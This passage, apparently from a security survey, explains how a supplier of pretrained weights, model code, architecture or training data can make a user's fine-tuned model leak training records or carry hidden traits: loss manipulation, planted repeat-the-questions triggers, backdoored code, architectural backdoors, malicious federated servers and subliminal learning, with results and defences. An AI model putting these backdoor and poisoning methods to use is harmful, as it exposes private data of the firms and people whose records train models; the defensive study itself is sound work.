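Feng and Tramèr expect a user whose training collapses to try again with other settings. Unless the user also downloads a different model, the second run starts from the same weights, with all the traps still unused.

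## Pretrained weights that make the fine-tuned model leak its training data

Feng and Tramèr's data traps store training examples in particular units, which leaves odd patterns in the weights. A supplier can also increase leakage without traps, by changing how strongly the whole model memorises the user's data or by teaching the model to repeat that data on request. The attacks in this section require only black-box access to the finished model.

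### Changing the loss on chosen records

Membership inference usually relies on the loss, which fine-tuning lowers more on the training examples than on other examples. An attacker who has a copy of a record can therefore query the model with it and, if the loss is unusually low, guess that the user trained on that record. The guess is often wrong, because some texts are easy to predict even for a model that was not trained on them.

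A supplier who has copies of certain records may want to find out later whether the user trained on them. Another paper whose title begins *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) shows how the supplier can guess more reliably by changing the model's loss on those records before releasing the weights.

For image models, the supplier raises the loss. Suppose two pictures each have a loss of 1 in a clean model, and the user trains on only one of them. Their losses might end at 0.5 and 0.8, which is too close to tell them apart. If the supplier first raises both losses to 9, fine-tuning might bring the training picture down to 1 and leave the other at 6. To keep the model useful, the supplier minimises

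α × (average loss on ordinary data) − (1 − α) × (average loss on the chosen records)

where α sets the balance between the two aims.

Raising the loss on the chosen records worked poorly for language models, perhaps because their loss is harder to raise. The supplier therefore changes the minus sign in the training objective to a plus, which makes the model memorise all the chosen records before release. Fine-tuning then reinforces the records that are in the user's data, while the model gradually forgets the others.

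The table gives the share of training records that the supplier identified with its cut-off set to wrongly flag 1% of other records. Random guessing would identify 1%. GPT-Neo is a small language model with 125 million weights, and ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT for medical notes.

| Model and records | Clean weights | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 pictures | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 pictures | 5.9% | 16.4% |
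| CLIP, ImageNet pictures | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo, invented names and contact details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-Neo, records from a public privacy dataset | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented patients with rare diseases | 2.4% | 93.3% |

The GPT-Neo tests made the supplier's attack easier by including each record ten times in the user's training text, whereas most of the billing firm's letters would appear only once.

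Even with a high detection rate, most of the records the supplier flags as training data can be wrong. Suppose the supplier tests 10,000 records, of which the user trained on 100. At the rates for the public privacy dataset, it would correctly flag about 87 and wrongly flag 99, so fewer than half of the flagged records would be training data. If the user had started from clean weights, the supplier would correctly flag about five and again wrongly flag 99.

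The alteration also exposed records that the supplier had not chosen. In the same dataset, it allowed the supplier to identify 66% of these records, compared with 87% of the chosen ones. (The paper prints 0.664%, but the neighbouring figures show that the percent sign is a mistake.) The supplier would still need a copy of a record to test whether it was in the training data, but could obtain that copy after releasing the weights.

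A user would have little reason to suspect that the weights had been altered. GPT-Neo reached a validation loss of 3.19 from both clean and altered weights, and ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning was 74.8% with altered weights and 75.0% with clean ones. The altered ClinicalBERT even had a much lower loss than the clean version at first (1.42 against 5.01 on the user's kind of notes), because the supplier had trained it on similar notes to preserve its ordinary performance.

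Wen and colleagues also looked for individual weights in ClinicalBERT that change only if the user trains on a particular record. Each run produced about 200 candidates, with no consistent overlap across eight runs. Amplifying units associated with medical facts didn't work either. Their successful attack changes the model's overall response to the records and doesn't depend on how any single weight changes.

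### Weights prepared for the user's stopping rule

The attack in *PreCurious* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) requires the supplier to have other texts of the same kind as the user's, but not copies of the records themselves before release. Along with the weights, the supplier publishes a training guide that can recommend when to stop training and which fine-tuning method to use.

Training a language model on a new kind of text first teaches it the general vocabulary and style. Further training increasingly memorises particular texts. The best starting point for the attacker depends on how the user decides when to stop:

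- If the user trains for a fixed number of passes, the supplier releases an "accelerated" model, which it has already trained on similar texts. The user's training then starts close to the stage where memorisation dominates.
- If the user stops at a certain validation performance, the supplier releases a "lagging" model, which it has deliberately weakened. The user needs more passes to reach the same performance, so the model sees every training text more often.

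A supplier who knows the fine-tuning method can tailor the weights to it. For example, the user may keep the supplied weights fixed and train only adapters, which are small extra layers. These adapters start from random values and normally need some training before they fit the rest of the model. The supplier can add its own random adapters, train the rest of the model while keeping them fixed, and remove them before release. Liu and colleagues found that this preparation still worked when the user's adapters started from different random values.

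Like the pretrained weights that Annamalai and De Cristofaro tested, the simplest accelerated model could just as well come from an honest supplier.

The supplier has another advantage when it queries the finished model. To allow for texts that are easy to predict, it subtracts the loss of a reference model that hasn't seen the user's data:

score = loss in the fine-tuned model − loss in the reference model

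A very negative score suggests that the user trained on the text. Liu and colleagues found that the best reference was the released model itself or a slightly better one. Honest suppliers also make this test easier for outsiders, because public base models give attackers a reliable reference, as Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*.

Prepared weights mostly help an attacker who has a good reference model. In a test that fine-tuned adapters on the Enron emails, lightly prepared weights raised the chance that an attacker without a reference model would rank a training email above one not used in training only from 55.0% to 55.3%. Guessing would give 50%.

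The table shows results for GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, after 20 passes over the user's data. Detection is again the share of training texts that the attacker identified at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The attacker had a reference model in both cases. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per word or word part, so a lower number means better predictions. PTB is a collection of financial news.

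| Fine-tuning and data | Detection, clean | Detection, PreCurious | Validation perplexity, clean | Validation perplexity, PreCurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, Enron emails | 14.2% | 30.2% | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| Full, PubMed papers | 90.2% | 100% | 17.4 | 15.5 |
| Full, PTB | 66.5% | 100% | 27.7 | 22.3 |
| LoRA, Enron emails | 3.1% | 17.4% | 20.1 | 17.1 |
| LoRA, PubMed papers | 26.6% | 52.7% | 19.2 | 16.8 |
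| LoRA, PTB | 36.7% | 98.0% | 32.0 | 23.1 |

Full fine-tuning on PubMed leaked most of its members even from clean weights, so a malicious supplier could add little. The added leakage matters more for LoRA, which usually leaks less.

A later conference poster by Liu and colleagues highlights a 131-fold increase for PubMed, from 0.52% to 68.33%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. These percentages imply a test on about 2,100 training texts, with a similar number of other texts. That is too few to measure a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, so the figures at 1% are more reliable.

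### What the user sees when choosing a stopping point

An accelerated model gives the user better results after the same number of training passes. If the billing firm fine-tuned a chat model on its letters and compared the supplier's weights with clean ones, it would choose the supplier's. Validation perplexity doesn't measure how well the model predicts the letters it was trained on, so leakage can rise while the validation results keep improving.

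Suppose the firm plans to stop training at a perplexity of 20. A clean model might get there in six passes over the letters and a lagging one in 15. Both would finish with the same perplexity, but the lagging model would have seen each letter 2.5 times as often. The firm would notice the poor start and slow progress, but it could attribute them to the difficulty of its letters.

A lagging model is riskier for the supplier because a user who gives up on training early is left with a poor model that leaks little. The most effective part of the model to weaken also differed between adapters and LoRA, so the supplier benefits if the user follows the recommended method.

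Testing the downloaded model for leakage before training it wouldn't help the user much. On all three datasets, tests on the released models separated the user's future training texts from other texts no better than guessing, because the models had not been trained on either. The supplier could also restore some layers to their original values, which made the model look more normal but usually weakened the attack.

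### An instruction to repeat training questions

An attacker who wants the user's data often has no copy of it to test. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a supplier who can recover the training text by sending ordinary messages to the fine-tuned chat model.

Companies usually fine-tune chat models on pairs of questions and answers. The questions can be valuable, since a competitor who has them can get new answers from another model. Before release, the supplier trains its model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a training question that begins with a given word, or by refusing if there is none.

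At this stage, the model can repeat only the supplier's own questions. The user's fine-tuning then teaches it new ones, and the secret instruction retrieves those too. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model trained on whole conversations learns to predict what users write, but a chat service lets outsiders see only what the assistant writes. The secret instruction makes the assistant write what the model predicts a user would write.

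The supplier prepared the models using 5,000 general instructions. The user then trained them for five passes over 5,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of general instructions, or from a finance dataset. Almost none of the user's questions had appeared in the supplier's data.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a question the model reproduced before its first mistake:

match = 2 × (length of the identical beginning) / (length of the real question + length of the output)

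If a real question and an output both have 20 words and share only the first eight, the match is 16/40, or 40%. The table gives the best match among ten outputs, averaged over opening words that occurred in the user's data.

| Model | Dolly, clean | Dolly, planted instruction | Finance, clean | Finance, planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion weights | 23.5% | 49.4% | 19.4% | 38.4% |
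| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 27.4% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 29.8% | 81.5% | 28.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 33.0% | 81.3% | 38.2% | 76.5% |

Larger models in the same family leaked more. With 15,000 outputs, the supplier recovered 39.6% of the Dolly questions word for word from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. For a clean model, the paper reports 5.0% in one place and 9.1% in another.

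In the most realistic setting, the supplier didn't know the opening words of the user's questions. It tried common ones from public datasets and generated 2,000 outputs for each one it judged to be a real opening word. At best, it recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 questions, or about 3,800. In many settings, 50 common words were enough to recover more than half of the questions, though that takes up to 100,000 outputs.

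Under ideal conditions, where the supplier knew every opening word and how many questions began with it, the supplier recovered 94.9% of the questions from the largest Qwen model, using about a million outputs.

The attack doesn't seem to depend on similar surrogate data, although one piece of evidence for this is unreliable. The paper's results for mathematics problems are identical to its finance results, which looks like a copying error. A separate test on mathematics problems gave an average match of 51%, so the attack probably works on them.

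### What the supplier needs, and how sure it can be

Wen and colleagues' attack suits a supplier who wants to know whether a company trained on particular documents, and Zhang and colleagues' attack suits a supplier who wants to copy an unknown dataset.

| | Wen and colleagues | PreCurious | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs before release | Copies of some records, and other data of the same kind | Texts of the same kind, ideally also the user's stopping rule and training method | General questions and answers |
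| Needs after training | The model's probabilities for a record | The model's loss on a text, and a reference model | Ordinary chat messages, in large numbers |
| Mainly reveals | Whether the user trained on a record | Whether the user trained on a text | The user's questions |
| Evidence that a result is real | A loss beyond a tested cut-off | A score beyond a tested cut-off | Repeated identical outputs |

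In Wen and colleagues' attack and the membership tests of PreCurious, the supplier already has the text it is testing. It can measure how often its test gives false alarms on similar texts and use that to judge roughly how far to trust a result.

A recovered question is harder to verify, because a language model can invent a plausible question about money transfers that was never in its training data. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the supplier can look for outputs that the model repeats exactly, since memorised questions are likely to recur. This isn't proof, because the model can also repeat an invented question. The supplier could tell real opening words from false ones with about 80% accuracy on Dolly and 70% on the finance data, though accuracy was usually above 90% for the most common words.

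*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) tries to remove this uncertainty by adding a code that lets the attacker verify a recovered secret. The attacker supplies altered model code as well as weights, and so has more power than the suppliers considered here. The paper also argues that methods relying on meaningful opening words miss passwords and access keys, which are rare and look random. An attacker who recovers most of a company's questions may therefore still miss its most sensitive details.

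*From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026) cites another follow-up, *Rigging the Foundation* (2025), which manipulates pretraining to improve membership inference. These studies extend the idea to new attacks rather than independently repeating the original experiments.

### LoRA, longer training and restricted outputs

LoRA normally protects training data quite well. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested an attack on GPT-2 fine-tuned on news articles, with no malicious supplier involved. The attack detected 82.6% of the training texts after full fine-tuning but only 1.5% after LoRA.

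LoRA protects less against leakage when the supplier is malicious. With Wen and colleagues' altered weights, LoRA reduced detection on the privacy dataset from 87% to 33%, still far above the 2% from clean weights. PreCurious reached 98% on PTB with LoRA. For the smaller Qwen model, Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same average match with LoRA (30.6%) as with full fine-tuning (29.8%).

Wen and colleagues tested other changes that a user might make for efficiency or to restrict what outsiders see:

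| User's choice | Detection, clean weights | Detection, altered weights | Validation loss with altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.9% | 87.4% | 3.19 |
| LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% | 3.38 |
| LoRA on a model stored at 8 bits | 1.8% | 6.5% | 3.43 |
| LoRA on a model stored at 4 bits | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3.43 |
| Noise in the word embeddings during training | 4.8% | 72.5% | 3.19 |
| Finished model stored at 8 bits | 4.9% | 69.6% | Not given |
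| Finished model stored at 4 bits | 4.5% | 15.0% | 3.58 |
| Only the five highest probabilities shown | 2.8% | 44.8% | Not given |
| Watermark in the output | 4.8% | 71.3% | Not given |

Lower precision during LoRA training gave the best protection and increased the loss by 0.24. Storing the finished model at 4 bits gave less protection and increased the loss by 0.39, which raises perplexity from about 24 to 36. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, storing the finished model at 8 bits didn't reduce extraction at all.

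Removing duplicates from the training data reduces leakage, but not enough to cancel the effect of PreCurious. Even after heavy deduplication, the crafted model leaked more than a clean model trained on the original data. The crafted model also leaked much more than the clean one under strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training.

Longer training makes the planted instruction more effective. Zhang and colleagues found that the match kept increasing for up to ten passes over the user's data, though more slowly after seven or eight. Unlike in an ordinary backdoor attack, the supplier wants the model to repeat the user's data, and each extra pass helps the model remember them.

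A suspicious user could ask the model to repeat its training questions. This might expose the attack if the supplier's instruction is in plain English, since a differently worded request still recovered 27% of the questions, compared with 5% from a clean model. When the supplier's instruction was a string of nonsense, the plain request recovered only 6%, while the nonsense recovered 36%. Adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the user's training data didn't stop the attack. One Llama model refused more often, but the supplier could discard the refusals and ask again.

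Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of their main defences is satisfactory, but a simple defence in their appendix works. The user calculates the loss only on the answers, so the model isn't trained to predict the questions. This reduced the average match for the smaller Qwen from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% for a clean model that had trained on the questions. The paper doesn't measure how the defence affects the quality of the user's model. The version of the TRL training library used in the experiments trained on the questions by default, so a user would have to change that setting.

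This would protect the billing firm's letters if the letters were the questions and the firm's replies were the answers. The model could still memorise the replies, which might repeat a patient's name or diagnosis.

### Differential privacy

DP-SGD stopped the planted instruction from working, but it also made the model much less accurate. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 5,000 mathematics problems. With ε = 8, the average match fell from 50.9% to 1.0%, but accuracy on new problems fell from 14.0% to 2.2%. Training took about 1.5 times as much memory and time. Even at ε = 100, which guarantees practically no privacy, the match was only 1.3% and accuracy 4.6%. The model learned so little from the data that these tests are weak evidence of how well DP-SGD would protect a model that performs well.

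PreCurious had little effect under DP-SGD, which Wen and colleagues didn't test. When the user trained adapters on PTB with ε = 1, the supplier identified 14.0% of the training texts at a 10% false-alarm rate, compared with 10.0% from clean weights. At the strictest false-alarm rate tested, the supplier identified a smaller share than from clean weights.

Some of this small increase may be due to chance. Under the guarantee at ε = 0.05, the supplier can identify at most about 11% of the training texts on average at a 10% false-alarm rate, whatever the initial weights, but Liu and colleagues measured 12.9%. Judging by the percentages, the test used about 349 training texts, few enough that sampling variation could explain the difference.

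The user would still see a strong reason to choose the supplier's weights, which gave a validation perplexity of 26 at ε = 1, compared with 69 for the clean model.

Liu and colleagues also report that PreCurious helps extract text under DP-SGD. At ε = 0.05, 58% of the five-token sequences in the generated samples also appeared in the user's training data, compared with 39% for the clean model. For 50-token sequences, the share was slightly lower than for the clean model, at 18% against 21%. Five-token sequences are often common phrases, so matching them is much weaker evidence that private passages were recovered.

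### Scrubbed data and offline training

Suppose the billing firm publishes a research copy of its letters with all names, phone numbers and email addresses blanked out, then fine-tunes a model on the originals. Liu and colleagues tested a similar case with the Enron emails. The supplier trained its weights on a scrubbed version of the user's data, so the model had already learned the sentences around each missing detail, and the user's training only had to add the details.

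They measured the result with a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real secret)

The rank is the secret's position when all possible secrets are sorted from most to least likely, using the probability the model assigns them. There are 26¹⁰ possible ten-letter strings, so a secret ranked first has an exposure of about 47. Liu and colleagues estimated the ranks from a fitted curve instead of testing every string. After training with ε = 0.05, three email addresses passed the threshold of 47 with the supplier's weights, and none did with clean weights.

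This result seems surprising for such a strict privacy budget, but it is possible because the guarantee may be covering only one training example at a time. If an address appears in 60 examples, the guarantee limits the effect of removing all of them to a factor of *e* raised to 60 × 0.05, or about 20, compared with 1.05 for removing one. The result is also weaker evidence than addresses read directly from the model's output, because it relies on estimated ranks.

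The firm could instead scrub personal details, such as phone numbers, from the letters before training, so that the model couldn't reveal them. But a letter about a broken hip on a particular ferry might still identify a patient, and membership inference could reveal that the letter was in the training data. The supplier that Zhang and colleagues describe could also copy the scrubbed questions, which might be the firm's most valuable data.

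Training on a computer with no network connection doesn't prevent these attacks, because the information comes out later, in the deployed model's ordinary responses. The firm would also have to prevent outsiders from querying the finished model, or at least limit how much they can ask and see.

Keeping the base model's name secret wouldn't provide much protection either. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the supplier can plant a fixed, meaningless reply to a second secret message, then send that message to any public model to check whether it was built on the supplier's weights. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the smaller Qwen gave the expected reply in 99% of attempts and the 8-billion-parameter Llama in 81%, while models without the planted reply never gave it.

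## Suppliers who control more than the weights

In the basic case, the supplier hands over a file of weights once and plays no part in the training. Many real suppliers provide more. A model may come with its own program code or an unusual design, and some suppliers send new weights repeatedly or also provide training data. In the roles that Duddu and colleagues distinguish, such a supplier is a model provider who is also a code or data provider, or who works with one. Each addition lets the supplier influence another stage of training and makes one of the user's usual checks less reliable.

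### Code that runs during training

The billing firm's software can build its network because the download uses a standard design. Newer models often have designs that the standard libraries lack, so the supplier publishes the code that defines the network, and the user has to run it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* found that nearly half of 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, require users to run such code. It also cites a study by Siddiq and colleagues, who counted more than 45,000 repositories across five platforms with model code that runs automatically. None of the platforms isolates this code from the rest of the user's system. These figures show how many models could carry malicious code but don't measure how often anyone has published any.

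A weights file that holds only numbers can harm the user only through what the network calculates, whereas malicious code can do anything the user's account allows, such as reading other files and, on a connected machine, sending them away. The attack in the study combines the two. The supplier's code takes part in the training, but the stolen data leave through the finished model's answers, as with Zhang and colleagues' planted instruction.

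While the model trains, the attacker's code searches for text that looks like an access key, a phone number or a similar secret, and makes the model memorise it. Because the code processes the user's data directly, it can pick out the few items worth stealing, while a supplier who controls only the weights has to prepare for data it has never seen. After deployment, the attacker retrieves the memorised secrets by sending the model ordinary messages.

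In the main tests, the user fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion weights, using LoRA, on programming tasks, medical questions or emails. The researchers had inserted artificial secrets into the training text. The attacker recovered 98.4%, 100% and 99.1% of them exactly, respectively, whereas the planted instruction recovered none. Performance on the user's task was at most 3% lower than after clean training. The attacker also recovered 100% after full fine-tuning on the medical data. However, the attack has limited capacity. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text instead of 0.37%, the attacker recovered only 67%, or 85% when the model had eight billion weights.

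Artificial secrets make recovery easy to measure, but they don't show whether the code would detect real ones. In a separate test on genuine company emails, the code found 98.9% of the sensitive items, and about 16% of what it flagged was not sensitive.

A supplier who provides code makes the training log unreliable, because the code helps calculate the loss and can make the reported loss look normal while the model learns something else as well. Any other figure that the code produces deserves the same caution. The attack made training take 13.8% longer and use 0.55% more memory, but a user would need a clean run for comparison to notice. Four programs that scanned the code raised no alarm. Two AI models reviewed it 30 times in total and never recognised the attack, although both remarked that the code was non-standard.

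DP-SGD with ε = 4 stopped the attack completely but also removed more than half of the model's gain from fine-tuning. According to the study, the supplier's code could also switch DP-SGD off, so the user can't be sure that it is running.

### A backdoor in the network's structure

The billing firm could throw away the supplier's weights and train from fresh random ones, if it had enough data and money. This would remove every attack that depends on the supplier's weights, but it wouldn't remove a backdoor that the supplier has put into the architecture, as Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*.

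In an ordinary image network, a picture passes through the layers one after another. Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a second route from the picture straight to a late layer. The operations on this route have no trainable weights, and they output roughly zero unless the picture contains a small black-and-white checkerboard. When it does, they add numbers to the late layer that are large enough to overwhelm everything the network has computed about the picture.

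Training can't change the route itself, because the route contains no weights. The rest of the network could in principle learn to cancel the route's effect, but only if the user's own pictures activate it, so the trigger has to be rare. The checkerboard replaced an earlier trigger, any small white patch, because such patches occur in ordinary pictures.

They first tested networks that a user runs exactly as supplied. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. The "handcrafted" attack edits the weights of a finished network directly.

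| Attack | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets (poisoned data) | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Each row shows whichever of 50 trained networks worked best for the attacker. This is fair because a real attacker could also train many networks and publish the most effective one.

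All three backdoors worked on the network as supplied, but they differed in how well they survived further training by the user. In one test, the supplier trained a network on German traffic signs and the user fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after a single pass over the data and the BadNets backdoor faded gradually, but the architectural one remained. In the hardest test, the user replaced all the weights with fresh random values and trained the network to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. This removed the two weight-based backdoors. With the architectural backdoor, the checkerboard still cut accuracy to about an eighth of its normal level, no better than guessing, and in the paper's example the network labelled every face as Will Smith.

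A user who checks random initial weights by drawing a new set and comparing the results will also miss an architectural backdoor, because both networks contain the same extra route.

One weakness of the attack is that the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the network gives, because it doesn't know what the final weights will be and the layers after the extra route treat all classes alike. The wrong answer was Will Smith only by an accident of training. At the billing firm, a trigger of this kind would send letters to an arbitrary queue, much as a BadPre trigger would. To choose the queue, the attacker would need a more irregular design or several triggers.

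The second weakness is that the extra route is visible in the design. Bober-Irizar and colleagues recommend rejecting any architecture with such a connection between input and output. The residual connections in ordinary image networks also skip layers, but the image passes through trainable weights before it reaches them. An attacker can't easily do without a direct route either. When the researchers searched automatically for architectures with a backdoor, training removed nearly all the backdoors within a few passes through the training data.

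A user who reads the design can therefore catch this attack, unlike most backdoors in weights. It is harder to know whether a repaired network is clean. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that no mainstream benchmark contains networks with labelled malicious structures, so researchers have no standard way to measure how completely a repair has removed such a structure.

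### New weights in every round

In federated learning, the server sends the participating users new weights every round and receives the gradients computed on their data. A malicious server is therefore a supplier of initial weights that can attack in every round and see how the users' data affects those weights.

A server that sends new weights each round is in a much stronger position than a supplier who hands over weights once. The server sees the gradient of each step, not just the total change over a run, so it doesn't need data traps that switch off after one capture. It can send harmful weights in one round and sound ones in the next, so it doesn't have to keep the model useful in every round. It also has less need for surrogate data, because it can learn something about the user's data from one round's gradients before choosing the next weights.

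In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021), the server makes inconspicuous changes to the weights before sending them and recovers some of the user's data exactly. *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (2022) shows that averaging gradients over a large batch doesn't protect the user. Suppose a user averages over 100 letters, and the server has chosen weights that make one letter's gradient 1,000 times as long as each of the others. The other 99 gradients add up to a length of at most 99 units, compared with 1,000 for that one, so the average is almost a copy of it. In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023), the server runs this attack over several rounds to collect several gradients from the same user.

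Newer attacks need even less knowledge. The server in *No More Guessing* (2026) needs only the range of the input values and has no similar data to practise on. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) showed that a server that can also alter the architecture can obtain exact copies of the user's data, even from large batches.

A supplier who sends new weights every round can evade a check that the user makes only once. If the supplier sends harmful weights in just one intermediate round, the first weights and the finished model may both be good. A sudden rise in the loss would be a warning, but the user expects the weights to change every round and can't tell how the other participants' data should have changed them. *No More Guessing* assumes that users apply the weights they receive without checking them.

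The server may be in a much weaker position if users check what it sends them. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, report that basic monitoring often detects these attacks. They conclude that the attacks can't be both highly effective and well hidden, especially when the network uses normalisation and the users train by federated averaging. In federated averaging, each user takes several training steps before reporting back. The server then sees only the sum of several gradients, so it again faces part of the basic supplier's problem. *No More Guessing* assumes the most favourable case for the server, in which each user takes a single step on all of its data. The strongest results therefore apply mainly to users who report after every step and never check what they receive.

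### Training data that pass on a hidden trait

Suppose the billing firm has too few complaints to train on, so it buys 10,000 artificial ones written by the supplier's model. The firm reads them and finds nothing wrong. A 2025 discovery called subliminal learning suggests that this check may not be enough.

Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, instructed a language model (the teacher) to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model (the student) on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls, although it had seen only numbers from the teacher. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes program code or step-by-step reasoning. The effect occurs mainly when teacher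 and student start from the same weights.

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why the starting weights matter. In a simple form, the argument goes like this. Teacher and student have the same weights, and one small training step on the teacher's own task changes the teacher's weights by *d*. The student then learns to copy the teacher's output on some unrelated input. If *a* lists how fast that output changes with each weight, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *a*·*d*. The student's training step is η(*a*·*d*)*a*, and its inner product with the teacher's step is

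η(*a*·*d*)²

Because a square can't be negative, the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input, and usually moves partly along with it. The teacher's step lowered the loss on the teacher's own task, so the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a network has two weights and outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, and the unrelated input is (3, 1). If the teacher's step was (0.1, −0.2), its output on this input changed by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's step is 0.1 × 0.1 × (3, 1) = (0.03, 0.01). The inner product of the two steps is 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001, which is positive even though the input had nothing to do with the teacher's task. If the student had started from different weights, the gap between the outputs would mostly reflect the different starting points, and the argument would fail.

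Like Kurita and colleagues' penalty, the theorem covers a single step from the shared weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a whole training run in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their small network had ten outputs for the MNIST digits and three extra, meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits with the first ten. The student started from the same random weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of pure noise.

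The student never saw a digit, but it classified an average of 55% of the test digits correctly over 100 runs, where guessing would give 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The inner product between the two gradients was positive in 78% of the steps but always small, with an average similarity of 0.008 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed in the teacher's direction, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still copied the extra outputs equally well. This is good evidence that many small movements in the teacher's direction cause the effect, at least in small networks.

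### How far a data seller could rely on it

In language models, the effect depends heavily on how the user trains. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with seven billion weights on 10,000 number sequences generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. They varied the system prompt, which is a standing instruction at the start of every conversation, and the rank of the LoRA matrices, which is their narrow dimension (8 in the earlier 1,000 by 8 example). The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves, against a baseline of 8.9%.

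| Prompt in training | Prompt in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | Same | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | Same | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA, and only with optimisers such as Adam, not with plain SGD. This attack therefore requires LoRA, even though LoRA offers some protection against FAB and data traps. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an unstable channel, and their results support this. A supplier who doesn't control the user's settings couldn't rely on it. But the effect can be strong when the settings happen to suit it,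 as the third row of the table shows.

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for why the data look innocent. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which affects both what it writes about animals and which numbers it chooses. The effect on the numbers is specific to that model. A student with the same weights learns the shift from the numbers, and with it the preference. In another model, the same numbers would not correspond to any such shift.

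Ordinary outputs may also carry less than these experiments suggest. The three extra outputs in the digit experiment existed only for the purpose of copying. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained a teacher to recognise digits correctly but to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. The student copied only the teacher's answers about digits. Convolutional networks picked up practically none of the confusion. A very narrow, fully connected network showed about 41% as much of it as its teacher did, and wider ones showed less. (The quantum networks that the paper is mainly about showed 95%.)

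A supplier who also sells data can attack without tampering with the weights. The firm could inspect the weights and test the model before training and find nothing, because the model acquires the trait later, when it trains on the letters. The data seller doesn't have to be the supplier of the weights. Anyone who knows which public model the firm starts from can download it and use it as the teacher.

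Reading the data does not reveal this attack, and neither do automatic filters that look for suspicious content. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) raises the same concern about apparently harmless data. However, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each answer, or paraphrasing the text, is enough to destroy the signal. A cautious firm could have an unrelated model reword the artificial letters before training on them.

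### Partners who share what they learn

The weights and the data may also come from two separate attackers who help each other. Duddu and colleagues collected 28 papers in which an attack during training makes an attack on the finished model easier. For example, poisoned training data can make membership inference more reliable for a partner who later queries the model.

Their own experiments include a case that applies to a malicious federated server. One attacker reconstructs some of the user's training examples from gradients and passes them to a second, who sees only the finished model. The second attacker tries to infer the proportion of men and women in a set of face pictures. In one comparison, its guesses were right 63% of the time without the reconstructed pictures and 88% with them. The reconstructed pictures helped only slightly with membership inference. At a false-alarm rate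 of 1%, detection on one dataset rose from 1.5% to 3.5%, then fell to 2.1% when the share of reconstructed pictures increased further, perhaps because imperfect copies mislead the attacker.

The survey doesn't examine the combination that matters most here, a supplier of initial weights working with a partner who chooses some of the training data. The partner could provide examples that set off the supplier's data traps, or tell the supplier what the user's data look like, so that it no longer has to guess with surrogate data. The survey lists adversarial initialisation, in which a supplier sets the starting weights so that training on clean data leads to a harmful result, among the attacks that researchers have not yet studied enough for it to cover. However, it classes the attacks of Feng and Tramèr and of Wen and colleagues as poisoning, although both work through the user's starting weights.

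## What the user can check before, during and after training

Before training, the billing firm can examine the file it downloaded. During training, it can watch how the weights change as the network learns from its letters, and afterwards it can test the finished model. Each check can detect an attack only if the attack changes what that check measures.

### Who published the file

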